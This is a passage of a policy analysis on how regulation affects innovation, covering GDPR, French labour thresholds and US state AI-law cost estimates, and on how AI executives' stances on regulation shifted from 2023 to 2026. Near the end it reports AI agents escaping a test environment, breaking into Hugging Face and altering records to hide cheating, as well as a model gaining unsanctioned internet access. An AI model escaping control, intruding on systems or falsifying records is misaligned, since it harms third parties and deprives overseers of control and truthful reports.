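Researchers can't measure innovation directly, so they measure things that tend to accompany it. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026), a Brookings Institution review, describes the problems with the usual measures. Spending on research and development (R&D) measures a firm's inputs rather than its outputs, and some of it may be compliance work. Patent counts depend heavily on the industry. Many firms don't answer surveys about their new products, and others exaggerate. Venture funding mostly reflects investors' expectations. These measures can also move in opposite directions. For example, a company that had to rebuild its databases because of a privacy law might spend more on R&D but launch fewer products that year.

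A law's effects are also hard to isolate because other conditions usually change at the same time. Critics often blame Europe's regulations for its share of the world's AI computing capacity, which is about 5 per cent. But Europe also has smaller venture capital markets and many separate legal systems, which would hold its start-ups back under any AI law.

The largest losses from regulation may go unrecorded. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants states to hold back from regulating AI, emphasises opportunity cost, which includes products that never appear because a rule discouraged someone from starting them. This cost is real, but to estimate it, researchers have to find similar firms that the rule did not affect.

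### The 50-employee threshold in France

Many duties in French labour law begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to compare how French firms behaved on either side of it.

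They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also looked at what happened when demand rose in the foreign markets a firm already sold to. Firms usually respond to higher demand by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The likely explanation is that a firm with 48 employees that invents something successful will have to hire people, and reaching 50 employees brings the new duties.

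Aghion and colleagues estimated from these results that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent. That would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent, leaving the economy about 3 per cent smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise be. They measured the behaviour near the threshold, but estimated the effect on the whole economy using a model fitted to that behaviour.

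The study found, however, that the rules reduced only incremental patents, those for small improvements, and not radical ones. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway has reason to try for an innovation big enough to justify the cost. In an abridged version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues cautioned that they had estimated the costs of the rules but had not weighed them against benefits such as job security.

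### What the GDPR did

Opponents of AI laws cite the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, more often than any other example. The most dramatic findings about it come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect in May 2018, and the rate of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent.

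The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The study estimated that in the long run the value consumers got from apps would be 32 per cent lower. That figure comes from a model and leaves out the value of privacy. Apps became less intrusive after the law, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

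Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then deleted apps that their developers had not updated, the largest such removal in the store's ten years. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared from the store on a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply. Apple's store was subject to the same law, but its number of apps stayed level that spring and then resumed a slow decline that had begun in 2016.

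Janßen and colleagues had considered whether changes in Google's policies explained the fall in apps, and thought the timing did not fit. The Oxford reply makes it hard to accept that those changes explain none of it. Apple's store is also an imperfect comparison, since Apple charges developers $99 a year and so loses abandoned apps continually. But if the GDPR mainly removed apps that were already abandoned, consumers lost little.

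The same study includes a survey that is not affected by the dispute about Google. In October 2019 the researchers questioned 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey covered only developers still in business, so it may understate the damage. The answers suggest that the GDPR reduced the supply of apps, though probably by much less than a third. The Oxford researchers accept that the regulation may have made some apps unviable.

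Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank that promotes free enterprise, cites their findings that the number of European deals fell by at least 17 per cent relative to American ones, and that the average deal raised up to 39.6 per cent less. The comparison is sensible, but it can exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves money from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the European total falls and the American total rises, so the gap widens by twice the amount Europe lost. The study also covered only the first months of the law.

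Carl Benedikt Frey and two colleagues examined company accounts in 61 countries. As Vinals Musquera and Brennen report, profits fell by 8 per cent on average and sales by 2 per cent at firms that sold heavily into the EU. Small technology companies lost more, while big providers of IT services had no significant loss. This finding supports the complaint that compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms, though it concerns profits rather than innovation.

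Together, these studies make it likely that the GDPR reduced investment and the number of new products, at least for a time. Their findings differ on the kind of innovation it affected. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite research in which firms under the GDPR moved from radical new products towards small improvements, the reverse of what happened in France. They also cite evidence that the law increased demand for privacy technology, and scholars who see no consensus on whether it helped or harmed innovation overall. The effect seems to depend on what a law makes harder, since the French rules penalised growth, while the GDPR restricted personal data, which many new products needed.

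### Rules that encourage innovation

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict environmental rules can make companies more innovative. They thought that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that a firm that has to reduce it may discover a cheaper way of working. They expected the savings to sometimes exceed the cost of compliance. Their evidence was mostly examples, and Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied the same year that with so many regulated firms, anybody could find a few that had gained.

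Later reviews support about half of the argument. In 2013 Stefan Ambec and three colleagues surveyed twenty years of research and found good evidence that environmental rules lead to innovation, but mixed evidence that the innovation covers the cost of complying. In 2017 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that such rules encourage cleaner technology and do little harm to competitiveness, but that the gains do not seem large enough to cover the regulated firms' costs.

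A rule can change what companies invent as well as how much. If an AI law led a developer to move fifty engineers from making its models more capable to making them harder to misuse, the number of new products would fall. Someone worried about misuse would still consider the change a gain, and no measure of innovation can settle whether they are right.

### The harm from uncertainty

Vinals Musquera and Brennen conclude that uncertainty about rules does more damage than the rules themselves. Companies that can't tell what the law will require tend to delay investing, particularly when they couldn't recover the money. For example, the first company to introduce a new kind of medical device spends about a third longer in the American approval process than companies that follow it, but the delay shrinks when the regulator publishes objective guidance. The devices still have to pass the same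 kind of review, so in this case clearer rules help even though they are no less strict.

Their evidence comes from many industries, but it is less clear-cut than their conclusion. One of the studies they cite is about uncertainty over monetary policy, which is very different from AI regulation. It is also hard to separate the effects of a rule from the effects of the uncertainty it creates, since almost every new law is unclear at first. One German developer told Janßen and colleagues that he had withdrawn several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". The GDPR's measured effects therefore probably include some harm from uncertainty.

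If they are right, some attempts to protect companies from regulation could hurt those companies. Vinals Musquera and Brennen think President Trump's December 2025 order may itself discourage innovation by adding to the uncertainty. The finding is also an argument against vague duties and repeated postponements. It gives companies a good reason to want a clear national law, but not to prefer having no law, because a developer without rules still has to guess what legislators and courts will do later.

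### How a think tank reached €31 billion

The best-known estimate of what the EU AI Act would cost began with a 2021 study of compliance costs by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, for the European Commission. CEPS took a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and calculated what the proposed duties on data, record-keeping, user information, human oversight and accuracy would cost a company that wasn't already doing any of these things. The total was about €29,000, or 17 per cent of the development cost.

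That summer the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology laws, said the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. It had applied the 17 per cent to forecasts of AI investment in Europe as a whole. At that rate, €31 billion implies investment of about €180 billion.

The CEPS researchers objected that this misread their study. The duties would apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems. The 17 per cent was also a maximum, because many companies already kept records and tested their products. Allowing for that, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for the same €170,000 system, or about 4 per cent.

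With these corrections, the €31 billion estimate falls to about €3 billion if one system in ten is high-risk. It falls to roughly €700 million if the 17 per cent figure is also replaced with 4 per cent, not counting the cost of official checks. All these figures are modelled estimates for the 2021 proposal, which had no separate duties for general-purpose models.

### From 328 jobs to 713,000

In *Unintended Costs*, a Common Sense Institute report, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) predicted that Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030.

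They got this number by assuming that the law would raise production costs by 1 per cent in six sectors, including health care, finance and housing, and entering that into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies. They said they chose 1 per cent because they wanted to be conservative, had little data, and wanted to show that even a "minimal cost burden" would do serious damage. None of these reasons rests on an estimate of what the law's duties would cost a hospital or a bank.

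A separate estimate in their report suggests how large the assumption is. Young and colleagues calculated that the rules on hiring and other personnel decisions would cost Colorado employers at most $99.4 million a year, and that this would eliminate 1,480 jobs by 2030. If each dollar of compliance cost eliminates about as many jobs in both estimates, a loss of 40,000 jobs would require costs of about $2.7 billion a year. The law covered far more than personnel decisions, so its total cost would have exceeded $99.4 million, but the report doesn't show that it would have been 27 times as high.

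The report's other well-known figure, about 30,000 jobs lost in the technology sector, was the last of three estimates. Young and colleagues first assumed that venture investment in Colorado would grow 17 per cent less than expected, as Jia, Jin and Wagman's study of the GDPR might suggest. That meant about $50 million of lost investment in 2026, and the model gave 328 fewer jobs by 2030. They then used the 39.6 per cent fall in the size of the average deal and got 764. Finally, they applied a 40 per cent cut to the whole technology sector's contribution to the state's growth, which gave 30,359. The finding behind that cut was about how much money European start-ups raised, but they applied it to a sector that makes up a fifth of Colorado's economy.

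Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, applied these methods to the whole country. They wrote that the Common Sense Institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" from Colorado's law, and that the same decline nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and reduce output by $53.7 billion by 2030. But the institute did not project that decline. It based its estimate of 40,000 lost jobs on higher production costs. In a review of other studies, it called the 1 per cent figure an assumption and calculated what would follow "if this were to occur" in Colorado.

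The assumption came from a June 2025 estimate by the James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, that strict AI rules would cost Florida $38 billion and 54,000 jobs a year. The institute wrote that "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient" because of red tape, and it also assumed that individual workers would become less productive. Young and colleagues defended the 1 per cent by noting that forecasters expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent to productivity growth. On that reading, regulation would cancel most or all of AI's benefit.

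| Predicted loss | Published by | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 328 jobs in Colorado | Young and colleagues | Venture investment grows 17% less |
| 30,359 jobs in Colorado | Young and colleagues | Technology adds 40% less to growth |
| About 40,000 jobs in Colorado | Young and colleagues | Production costs rise 1% in six sectors |
| 54,000 jobs a year in Florida | James Madison Institute | Businesses become 1% less efficient, and workers less productive too |
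| 92,000 jobs in the United States | Crenshaw and Richards | Small firms' AI investment slows by 0.17% |
| 713,000 jobs in the United States | Crenshaw and Richards | Productivity falls by 1% |

The results are also hard to reconcile. The James Madison Institute's $38 billion is nearly 2 per cent of Florida's economy. The same share of the American economy would be about $600 billion, about eleven times the Chamber's figure of $53.7 billion. The Florida model's additional assumption about workers explains some of the difference, but a method that produces such different results from the same 1 per cent is not a sound basis for a law.

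Crenshaw and Richards had some better evidence in a survey of small businesses. It found that 65 per cent of owners were worried about the cost of conflicting state laws, and a third said they would use AI less if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. This shows that the worry is widespread. But the owners were predicting how they would react to rules that most of them had never had to follow, while the German developers described what they had already done.

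Nobody can check the Colorado predictions, because the law never took effect. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News. The weaker law that replaced it in May 2026 still requires companies to document their systems (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to take care to avoid discrimination and the requirement for risk management programmes, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed in late November that the new law would apply from 1 January 2027. xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

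In June 2026, after the 2024 law was gone, the Colorado Chamber (2026) circulated a column that repeated the estimate of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion and blamed the law for an exodus of technology companies. If companies did leave over the law, uncertainty is a more likely reason than compliance costs, because the law never applied to them.

That October the US Chamber complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to do one and use it to decide how long businesses should have to prepare. He also objected that the attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. Both complaints are reasonable, and the cost analysis would be far more useful than the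 713,000 figure.

### The $600 billion dividend

In November 2025, while Congress was considering preemption, CCIA, another trade association, claimed in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion over ten years.

Most of the total, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. CCIA took a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI would make the American economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035, and calculated the tax on the additional output. The forecast was of the effect of AI, not of preemption, but CCIA labelled the economy with AI's benefits "with federal preemption" and compared it with one that had none of them. The estimate is therefore correct only if state laws would prevent AI from adding anything to American output for a decade. If preemption instead made AI's contribution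 5 per cent larger, the extra revenue would be about $27 billion.

The other $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumed that preemption would lead another 20 per cent of contractors' staff to use AI and that they would each become 15 per cent more productive. It had some survey evidence for the productivity gain but none for the increase in AI use.

### A correlation on the other side

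Supporters of regulation have used weak evidence too. During the fight over the ten-year moratorium, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, published *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025). Nonnecke compared the number of AI laws in each state with how often its residents searched Google for three chatbots. The correlations were 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.45 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

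A correlation of that size across fifty states is unlikely to be due to chance. Statistically, the number of laws accounts for about a fifth of the variation in searches, but this does not show that the laws caused any of it. California has many AI laws and many people who work in technology, and its technology workforce could explain both the laws and the searches. Public interest could also lead to laws, since legislators may take more interest in AI when their voters use it. Nonnecke acknowledged that stronger technology sectors and better digital infrastructure might be responsible, yet concluded flatly that state legislation "does not hinder" interest in AI.

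Her measures also relate only loosely to the claim she was answering. Counting laws gives a ban on fake election videos the same weight as a demanding rule for developers. Colorado, one of her examples of an active state, had not yet begun to enforce its AI Act. Searches for a chatbot show curiosity about existing products, while the industry's warning was about products that nobody would build. She measured a correlation, then asserted without testing that laws encourage adoption.

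### What carries over to frontier developers

The evidence about the GDPR applies best to laws like Colorado's first AI Act, because both required paperwork from large numbers of organisations, many of them small, and affected products with thin profits. The prediction that such a law would discourage some businesses from using AI had reasonable support, even if the job figures were of poor quality.

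It applies less well to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. These laws exempt small companies from their main duties, and they do not restrict anything a developer needs to build a model, whereas the GDPR restricted personal data. The French study is more relevant, because SB 53 also has a threshold, and a developer with revenue just under $500 million a year might hesitate to grow past it. If complying cost the $25 million that Scott Alexander allowed for a big company's safety testing, a developer just over the threshold would spend 5 per cent of its revenue on it. The actual cost would probably be lower, since a company of that size would test fewer models than Google does, but still enough to matter. Legislators could reduce the problem by making the duties increase gradually with revenue.

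The burden looks much smaller for the largest developers. Here are three possible compliance budgets as a share of the cost of training a model.

| Compliance budget | $100 million model | $1 billion model | $25 billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| $25 million | 25% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 100% | 10% | 0.4% |

The $100 million model is the smallest that SB 1047 would have covered, and $25 billion is the low end of Alexander's guess for GPT-6. The same rule could be a serious cost for a new competitor but negligible for OpenAI. Even the 1 per cent that Young and colleagues called minimal would be $250 million for a $25 billion model, ten times the $25 million Alexander allowed.

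Compliance also takes up the time of people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, who are scarce and could be doing other research. Delaying a model's release would cost even more. If a new model would earn its developer an extra $12 billion a year (an invented figure), each month of delay would cost $1 billion in lost sales, as much as 40 years of compliance at $25 million a year. Studies of paperwork are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a rule that delays releases.

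Economists will struggle to measure the effects of SB 53 the way they measured those of the French rules or the GDPR, because those studies compared large numbers of firms or millions of apps, and SB 53 covers only a handful of companies. But those companies have had to comply since January 2026 and must know roughly what it has cost them. If they published the figure, it could replace Alexander's guess and the assumed 1 per cent.

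## How AI company leaders changed their position on regulation

Some executives who warned against strict AI laws in 2025 had asked for them in 2023. Sam Altman's change is the easiest to examine because he testified to two Senate committees almost two years apart and answered similar questions.

### Altman in May 2023

Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the record that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asks each witness for two or three rules that Congress should make. Altman gave three:

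- A new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away.
- There should be safety standards, with specific tests that a model has to pass before its developer can release it. One would check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.
- Independent experts, and not just the company or the agency, should audit whether a model meets those standards.

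Sam Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need licences, but that developers would need them as they approached AGI. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the simplest threshold for licensing would be an amount of computing power, though he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects the heaviest rules, and said "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google.

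Altman already had reservations. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, he first said that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also opposed the six-month pause, because he thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar clock pause". (The rush transcript prints this answer under Senator Josh Hawley's name, but the speaker is clearly describing OpenAI's work on GPT-4.) He did expect OpenAI to sometimes find something it didn't understand and have to pause.

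Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with him. She said that existing regulators could do the work, and that laws should cover particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. At the end of the hearing, its chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, remarked that many industries say they favour rules and then object to every actual rule, but he thought these witnesses were sincere.

### Altman in May 2025

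On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he acknowledged that AGI would "create new risk areas" and said OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. He asked for "a lot more" infrastructure, meaning chips, energy and data centres, and did not propose a licence, a safety standard or an audit.

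In the Senate hearing reproduced in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman later called outside testing "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Lima-Strong's introduction to the transcript therefore describes the answer too broadly, as opposition to making developers vet their systems before release.

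He said American developers would fall behind if they faced stricter rules on training data than foreign rivals did, or could not build data centres and chip factories. These reasons had little to do with approval, since an agency that tested finished models would cause neither problem. He gave his one concrete example of delay later, when he said that OpenAI's staff joked about launching each new product everywhere except the EU, where "this long process" could leave users months behind. He did not name the law responsible. It is very unlikely to have been the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which did not apply until that August and do not require approval.

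Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he knew of nobody on his side of the committee who wanted European-style approval either, and asked whether companies could regulate themselves. Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good", but that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far. This was the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his mind.

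| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission before release | A licence for the most capable models | "Disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Tests that a model must pass | Industry works them out first, and government may then adopt them |
| Outside checks | Compulsory independent audits | Voluntary outside testing |
| Federal role | A new licensing agency | One "light touch" framework instead of many state laws |
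| Self-regulation alone | Not enough | Not enough |
| Competition with China | A danger to avoid when designing an agency | A main reason to avoid strict rules |

Altman therefore dropped most of the mandatory requirements from his proposals, though he still supported outside testing, some federal rules and releasing AI gradually so that people could get used to it. In 2023 he had worried about rules that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not, but by 2025 he said it was hard to imagine even OpenAI working out how to comply with "50 different sets of regulation".

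### The other companies

Microsoft made a similar change. In *Governing AI*, published nine days after Altman's first hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a new agency and licences for the most capable models. Testifying alongside Altman in 2025, he warned that pre-approval requirements "would really slow innovation". But he also told Cruz that the federal government could take the lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". Smith thought the country needed NIST, the federal standards institute, to set AI standards, while Altman thought its involvement could help but was not needed.

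Smith told the senators that if the United States didn't regulate AI, American companies could end up following Europe's rules. This had already happened with privacy. The United States never passed a national privacy law, so most large American companies follow Europe's, even at home. He also said a country can't influence the world's rules "if you do nothing". Opponents of AI laws seldom mentioned this reason to regulate. It is also a risk-risk argument, in which the countervailing risk comes from failing to regulate. The privacy example is good evidence that this can happen, though Smith did not show that Europe's AI rules would spread the same way.

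Anthropic asked for less in 2025 than in 2023, but it still supported compulsory rules. In July 2023 Amodei told the same Judiciary subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people make biological weapons. He wanted new models to pass safety tests involving outside experts and government specialists before release. By 2025 Anthropic was asking mainly for transparency, both in Amodei's article against the moratorium and in its support for SB 53. In January 2026 Amodei still described transparency legislation as "the right place to start", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

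Amodei was as worried as before. In its 2024 letters on SB 1047, Anthropic still expected serious misuse soon, but feared that regulators might require the wrong precautions. That fear is a reason to first require companies to publish what they do, and to require more once people know which precautions work.

Google's position changed less, because it had never asked for a licensing agency. In June 2023 it told the Commerce Department that it would rather have existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, with guidance from NIST, than have a new department for AI. In 2025 it went further and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more worried about AI than the company's lobbyists did. In May 2023 he, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and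 nuclear war. That October Hassabis called for an international body on AI like the one that assesses climate change.

Meta changed its position on regulation the least. LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, opposed rules on AI research in 2023, and the company was still opposing them in 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Elon Musk supported regulation fairly consistently. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, told reporters that September that AI needed a referee, and supported SB 1047 in 2024 while building a company that would have had to comply with it.

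Only some companies therefore reversed their position. OpenAI and Microsoft, the two that had called for licensing, moved furthest, and they were close business partners.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

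Amodei answered a week later in a public statement. He said that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He repeated that the company would prefer a federal standard to state laws, and added that it had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

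Fear of regulatory capture had already come up at the 2023 hearing, where Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher testifying beside Altman, warned of rules that would do little except "keep out the little players". Both were talking about a licensing agency, where capture is a serious danger because refusing a license could keep a competitor out of the market altogether.

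It is harder to see how SB 53 could do that. Its main duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals and consist mostly of publishing and reporting. Anthropic might still gain a little, since it already published a safety policy and would have less to change than a rival such as xAI. But the advantage would amount to a few employees' time, which is too little to justify a quarrel with the White House. Sacks offered no evidence of the strategy in his post, and even if he was right about the motive, he had not shown that the fear was unfounded.

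### Why they changed

At the 2025 hearing, neither Altman nor Smith cited new evidence that AI was safer than people had thought in 2023, which could reasonably have justified asking for weaker rules. Altman did say that ChatGPT made things up much less often than it used to, but that has little to do with biological weapons or with models that escape human control. In 2023 he had said that licences would become necessary as AGI approached, and in his 2025 statement he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. By his earlier reasoning, the need for a licensing agency had become more urgent.

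When Cruz asked about DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model that January, Altman said it was "not a huge deal", so it seems less likely that new evidence about China changed his mind.

Altman may also have been talking about different things at the two hearings. In 2023 he proposed a licence for a few very powerful future models, while Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general. Someone could support the first and still fear the second, which explains part of the contrast and is a reason not to treat "disastrous" as a simple contradiction. But Altman did not make this distinction himself. He mentioned no threshold above which approval might be sensible, either in his written statement or when Schatz gave him the chance.

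The change of government fits the timing better. In 2023 Altman was speaking to senators who wanted to regulate AI, and one of them asked whether he would be qualified to run the proposed agency. In 2025 he faced a chairman who compared official guidance to something out of Orwell, and the new president had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Altman wanted the government's help with power plants and chip factories, so he had good reason not to ask it for a regulator as well. The new administration can explain why he stopped asking for a federal agency, but not why OpenAI had resisted particular laws before. The company was already lobbying to soften the EU's draft law in 2022, and it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before the election.

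Commercial interest probably mattered too. By May 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI was part of a $500 billion plan to build data centres. Delaying a release would have cost OpenAI far more than in 2023. Altman admitted to "talking my book a little bit" when he told the senators how important it was that American companies win with their products.

This explanation would fit almost any position Altman took. If he had still wanted licences in 2025, critics would have said that he was trying to keep out competitors, as some did in 2023. His first testimony does not fit that criticism well, because he proposed to exempt small companies and told Kennedy that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Most likely, politics and commercial interest both made strict rules less attractive to him, and part of the contrast came from Cruz's question. Only OpenAI's internal records could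 show how much each factor mattered.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A company that expects its rivals to continue may reasonably refuse to pause alone and still want everyone to pause together. But after that, it was harder for outsiders to know what Anthropic would do if its own tests went badly.

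Altman's position in June was close to the one he had taken in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, he asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money to test models and to hire specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also asked it to reject proposals that would require companies to get federal approval before releasing models. President Trump had just signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let the government test models for up to 30 days before release.

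One of the dangers Altman now wanted the government to test for was biological weapons, which he had named in 2023 as a good reason to require a licence. He wanted officials to be able to find a dangerous model but not to stop its release. This makes it harder to believe that he objected only to requiring approval for AI in general.

Within three months Amodei and three of his rivals were calling for a slower pace. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the others responded the same day. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward". Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, as Hawley mentioned at Altman's first hearing, although Berkowitz says he had not joined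 earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

This time a leader did cite new evidence about risk. 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives Amodei's two main reasons. One was that AI's ability to improve itself with little human help had accelerated sharply since the summer. The other was an incident in July, when more than 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents used a message board to divide the work and altered records to hide their cheating. Amodei wrote that similar things had happened at several leading companies, including his own.

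The break-in was an observed case of developers losing control of their agents. Amodei's claim that a rogue group of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months was still a prediction. So was the estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing mass extinction within the decade. Others had doubted Amodei's sense of urgency before, but he had described what he saw happening, and other companies could check his account against their own tests.

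Politics had also changed, and it is only fair to consider the leaders' interests when they support regulation as well as when they oppose it. Berkowitz notes that elections were 51 days away, that legislators were demanding action, and that a voluntary slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to make the most advanced AI illegal. On the other hand, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, which was a damaging thing to say if he did not mean it.

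Altman and Amodei both promised to give outside evaluators the same access to their systems as employees. In 2023, Altman had proposed making independent audits a legal requirement, and his new promise revived part of that proposal as a voluntary commitment. His agreement to "pace the frontier" did not commit him to government approval. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), ABC News expected the agreement to be harder to put into practice than to reach.

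Sacks was unconvinced and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Eight days later, on 20 September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. OpenAI was reacting to particular faults and not to Sacks, but it showed that a leading developer could stop by itself.

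In November, Amodei turned his call into a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan went well beyond the transparency rules he had favoured in January, and in some respects beyond the licensing agency Altman had proposed in 2023. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too.

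### Whether slowing down was the danger

The events of 2026 showed that the leading developers no longer believed the broadest of the earlier warnings about restricting AI, though the events did not refute those warnings. Andreessen had written that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. If AI eventually prevents 1 per cent of the world's deaths, and OpenAI's 11-day pause delayed all of that progress by 11 days, the pause will have led to about 19,000 deaths. The real figure is probably far smaller, because other developers kept working. OpenAI evidently thought that finding out what had gone wrong was worth some delay.

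Belrose had warned that a pause would make AI more dangerous by depriving researchers of the chance to learn from stronger models. OpenAI, however, already had a strong model and paused to repair its controls after seeing the model do something unexpected. The company now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. This approach is much closer to the trial and error that Wildavsky recommended than to a long ban on research. Nobody knows yet how well the new controls will work against a more capable model.

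Altman's record fits this better than it fits either of his testimonies on licensing. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that it expected to slow down at critical junctures, and that May he told the Senate that there would be times when it had to pause. He opposed a pause imposed on a fixed date before anyone had found a specific problem. The pauses of 2026 were the kind he had said he would accept, but until then nobody outside the company could tell whether he meant it.

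Of the claims made against restricting AI, the one about China lasted best. Even while calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments. If they slow down by more, he expects Chinese projects to "pull ahead". Schmidt had opposed the pause proposed in 2023 for the same reason, but he concluded that there should be no slowdown at all.

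That limit may be tight. OpenAI's 11 days were about an eighth of the three-month lead over the best Chinese models that Raschka measured in December 2026. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of that lead, unless unreleased American models are further ahead. A second wait of the same length would put American developers behind unless they had rebuilt their lead in between or Chinese developers had also agreed to wait. Amodei therefore asked in his essay for international coordination, which U.S. law cannot provide on its own.

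## Lobbying spending and political action committees

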